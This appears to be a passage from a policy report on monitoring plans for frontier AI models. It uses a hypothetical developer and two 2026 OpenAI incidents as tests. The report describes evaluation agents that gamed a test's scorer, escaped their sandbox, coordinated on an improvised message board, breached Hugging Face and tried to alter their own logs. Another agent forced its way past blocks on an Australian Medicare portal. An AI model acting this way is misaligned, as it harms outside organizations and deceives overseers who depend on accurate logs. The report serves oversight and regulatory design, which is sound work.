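The plan should therefore attach the terms that Larkspur puts in its contracts. The terms could require customers to report serious misuse within a day, keep certain records, name a contact and pass the same duties on to anyone who resells the service. NIST's May workshop also identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and who is responsible for what. A clerk can check that the terms are attached, but an expert has to judge whether a company with five employees could follow them. Larkspur might do better to offer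 small customers a monitored version of the service instead.

Privacy also makes monitoring difficult. Activity logs may contain personal data that a customer can't legally share without consent, and Larkspur may have promised business customers never to look at their conversations. Larkspur could ask these customers to run its detector on their own computers and report only counts and confirmed cases. The plan would then need to state what share of total use these arrangements cover, because Larkspur's staff couldn't check what the detector had missed.

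### When the weights are public

Almost everything in the plan so far depends on conversations passing through computers that Larkspur or its customers control. If Larkspur published the weights, anyone could run a copy at home, remove the safeguards and retrain it for another purpose without any record reaching the company. One participant in the NIST workshops called models with published weights "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Larkspur couldn't calculate rates because it wouldn't know the total number of conversations, and it would have no accounts to suspend or service to withdraw.

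Some monitoring remains possible. Larkspur could:

- watch the copies that it and large cloud companies run as a service
- search public websites for modified versions that have lost their safeguards
- collect reports of harm from security researchers and the police
- put hidden patterns in the model's output so that investigators can trace it

These measures cover only some of the model's use, and probably the less dangerous part, since criminals have strong reason to run a private copy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists hidden patterns as one way to trace a model, but Rao and colleagues cite work finding that users can easily remove them from text.

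The actions in the plan would also have to change, because Larkspur couldn't stop serious misuse of this model. When it learned of such misuse, it could warn likely victims, help software companies fix the flaws involved, tell the authorities and decide not to publish its next model.

A regulator could exempt published weights from the plan, but that would favour the form of release that is hardest to reverse. It could also refuse every application to publish weights because it lacks a withdrawal procedure. That would turn a completeness rule into a ban on open models, and a legislature should decide openly whether to impose such a ban. It would be better to require a written statement of which uses the developer can't monitor and which actions it can't take. A clerk could check that the statement is there, and the reviewers assessing the application's merits would then have to decide whether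 the tests before release were strong enough to justify publishing the weights with little monitoring afterwards.

Larkspur could strengthen its case by first running the model as a monitored service for some months. In the example, users would have about 300 seriously harmful conversations in 30 days and Larkspur would catch about 270, so it would know far more about how people misuse the model than it knew before. This evidence would be limited because people who use a monitored service with safeguards may behave differently from people who have a private copy without them.

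### Outside checks

Larkspur wrote the tests, chose the levels and counted the flags itself, so the regulator needs someone independent to check them. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. For monitoring, the evaluators would assess whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they catch harmful behaviour, and whether the right people review the flags quickly enough.

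Each question requires different records. To check coverage, evaluators could send test activity through the live system and see whether the monitors detect it. For accuracy, they could recalculate the developer's reported catch rate and read a sample of flags to see how many were false. For review, they could trace old flags through the queue and count how many a later filter discarded before any person saw them. Larkspur could commit in its plan to keeping these records and showing them to the assessor, and a clerk could check that commitment against a list.

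The proposal concerns models that developers use internally, as did the first two such assessments, but a released service would have the same records. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the omissions affected their conclusions.

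Qualified evaluators are scarce, and an assessor that depends on a few large developers for work may hesitate to criticize them. The proposal partly addresses this with independence rules and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. An expert would still need to check who pays the assessor and whether Larkspur can end the contract after a bad report.

Findings also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their monitoring. The three-week assessment at Anthropic covered only part of one company's internal system. A clerk can compare the date of Larkspur's last outside report with the date of its current detector. If the detector is newer, Larkspur should have to say what has changed, and the expert would have to decide how much of the report still applies.

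## Two OpenAI incidents of 2026 as tests of a monitoring plan

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two outside organizations while working on tasks OpenAI had given them. The organizations were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance. OpenAI was already monitoring much of its internal work and has since disclosed a good deal about what its staff noticed and when. Both break-ins came mainly from models that OpenAI never meant to release.

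### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They turned an internal software service into a message board, got onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200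 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The estimates are rough because the investigators had slightly incomplete data and relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

The first warnings came about six weeks before the attack, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What staff did |
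|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders handling the 5 July alert still didn't know that the board existed |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a crash of the internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
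| 19 July | A security tool flagged odd use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

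On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to replace them, then learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' likely role that day and told the public the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely accepts this but says the signs are clearer in hindsight. That is a fair defence of the May team, which saw one agent behaving oddly, but a weaker defence of the decision on 27 June, when responders already knew that agents were using an improvised message board. METR did not examine how OpenAI handled the incident, so the public account of the alerts and decisions comes from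 OpenAI alone.

### Why a plan due at release would have missed the attack

The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. A law requiring a monitoring plan with every release application would not have required one for this model, because OpenAI would not have applied to release it.

GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-5.6 to partners in June, so a release law could have required a monitoring plan for it. But the plan would have described the version customers use, and the agents in the test ran without that version's safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public product could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test.

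Any duty triggered by release may miss the riskiest weeks, because developers test a model's most dangerous abilities before releasing it, often with safeguards off to learn what it can do without them. Those weeks may be over before a release application is due, and developers may never apply to release an experimental model.

A single monitoring plan could cover all of a developer's internal use. A developer may train dozens of slightly different versions of a model and discard most of them, and a separate filing for each would overwhelm the regulator. Larkspur could file its plan before first running a model above a set level of capability with access to software tools, and update it when its monitoring changed. The laws of California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, so a monitoring plan would extend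 an existing duty.

A monitor that only alerts staff shouldn't affect the score on a test, so a developer can leave it on when every other safeguard is off. Researchers might also object that safeguards spoil the tests, and a filter that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking.

A legislature that wanted to regulate only releases could still require the internal plan in every release application. Before it could sell its next product, Larkspur would then have to explain how it monitors its experiments. This would work for companies that depend on selling models, but not for one that kept its best models to itself.

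### The gaps a clerk could have found

If OpenAI had filed a plan for internal use with the ten items described in the previous section, the easiest gap to find would have been in coverage. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these monitors did not run on the evaluations behind the attack. If the plan had to list every kind of internal run and the monitors on each, a clerk would have seen a blank next to the cyber tests, where a monitor was probably needed most.

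Filling that blank might have prevented the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitors to spot such behaviour, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

A clerk could also have checked whether the plan had a rule for stopping a test, such as pausing any run in which agents reach the internet without permission. It is much less certain that staff would have followed the rule on 27 June. They were watching a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to probe for weaknesses, so someone could easily have decided that the alert was normal.

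The plan's conditions for restarting would have been even harder to judge on paper. OpenAI blocked the known routes out when it rebuilt the service, and early attempts to get out through the service failed. The rebuilt service might therefore have passed a replay of the incident, which the October practices recommend, on 7 July, but the agents found another route within about a day. A better test would have let capable agents look for new routes while staff watched.

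The logs raise a similar problem, because the agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read those records. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report when it finished its own. A clerk can check that a plan promises tamper-proof logs, but testing that promise requires someone to try tampering with them.

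### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent was researching government spending on medicines. It tried to get statistics from a public Medicare website, was repeatedly blocked and found a way around the blocks. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The statement also said the model was for internal use only, so a monitoring plan in a release application would have missed this incident too.

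The harm appears to have been small. The agent reached non-public files and wrote some of its own to the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI's delay in telling anyone caused more anger than the harm did.

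Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. (The dates mix time zones, and the gap is 83 days if both are in Australian time.) That period includes both the delay in detecting the incident and the delay in reporting it. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to government papers described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, so detection took up to 55 days and reporting took at least another 29.

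A stricter reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay. If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline like New York's, starting on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 58 days after the break-in and 26 days sooner than it did. New York's own deadline probably wouldn't have applied, because nobody was hurt.

OpenAI found the incident only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach either, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that it might never have been discovered without the company's email.

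The plan items on coverage and data would have mattered most for detection. A clerk could have checked whether live monitoring covered training runs with internet access and how long OpenAI kept its records. If OpenAI had deleted unflagged records after 30 days, the evidence would have disappeared on 18 July, more than three weeks before the security team wrote up the case. Long storage is easier to justify for internal experiments than for a public chat service, because the records contain far fewer private customer conversations.

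### OpenAI's explanation for the reporting delay

Kwon apologized at the hearing and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company had delayed contacting the affected organizations because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon said it had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information".

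An early notice followed by corrections would have served Services Australia better. The wish to get the facts right is understandable, since a false alarm would waste a government's time and damage the company, but after four weeks OpenAI's email apparently still contained a mistake. OpenAI told the agency there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, while the later statement quoted by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

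OpenAI also sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Kwon said that staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The agency's security team opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The portal stayed online until 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, so part of the delay was the government's fault.

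A completeness review could have caught a monitoring plan that set no deadline for telling outside victims. OpenAI may well have had no fixed rule to put in such a plan. In September it said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Kwon told the hearing that the company would support mandatory disclosure.

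The recipient of a notice is harder to specify in advance, because an agent with internet access could break into almost any organization. The plan could require notice to the victim and also name a default contact in each country, such as its national cybersecurity agency. In Australia, that agency first heard about the incident from Services Australia, five days after OpenAI's email. Even if the plan named the right contacts, someone would have to send them a test message to find out whether anyone answers.

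### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of Astra, its next major model, the requirement covers any internal or external use with tools. The requirement applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so its threshold is close to the capability trigger that a law on internal use would need.

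The company also announced changes to how staff respond:

- The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.
- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- New rules will specify which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.
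- OpenAI is building tools to halt whole categories of tests, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

If everything works, staff should pause a dangerous run within about an hour of the monitor detecting it. On 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin doing so. The difference matters because, at Hugging Face, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

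The new pause rule would have required a different decision on 27 June, since that alert was real. But "false alert" is open to interpretation. Staff who consider probing normal in a hacking test might call the alert false and let the run continue. OpenAI could prevent this by listing behaviour that always requires a pause, such as agents contacting one another without permission. It says it is developing such a list.

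After the Medicare incident, OpenAI promised to notify affected organizations immediately and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company has since told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents. Kwon said that real-time alarms during training had let OpenAI alert the state of New South Wales to a newer hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but the alarms evidently didn't stop the agent from getting in.

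### Testing the plan in operation

A regulator could test much of this with a drill. Suppose that during an internal test, Larkspur plants a harmless program that behaves like an agent leaving its sandbox. Larkspur runs the drill at 3am on a Sunday without warning the people on duty. An outside assessor records when the monitor detects the program, when somebody answers the page and when the run stops. Larkspur then sends a message marked as a test to the contact named in its plan, and the assessor times the reply.

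The law could require the results of a recent drill with every plan. A clerk could check that the report was included, that it was more recent than the latest change to the monitors, and that it gave each of those times. An expert would still have to judge whether the drill was realistic and the response fast enough. A plan that promised a pause within an hour would look much weaker if the pause took six hours in the drill.

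Drills work best for failures that somebody has thought of. Larkspur could rehearse its response to an agent reaching the internet, but it might not think to do the same for 1,200 agents organizing themselves on a message board. OpenAI had also tested its sandbox before the July attack, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.
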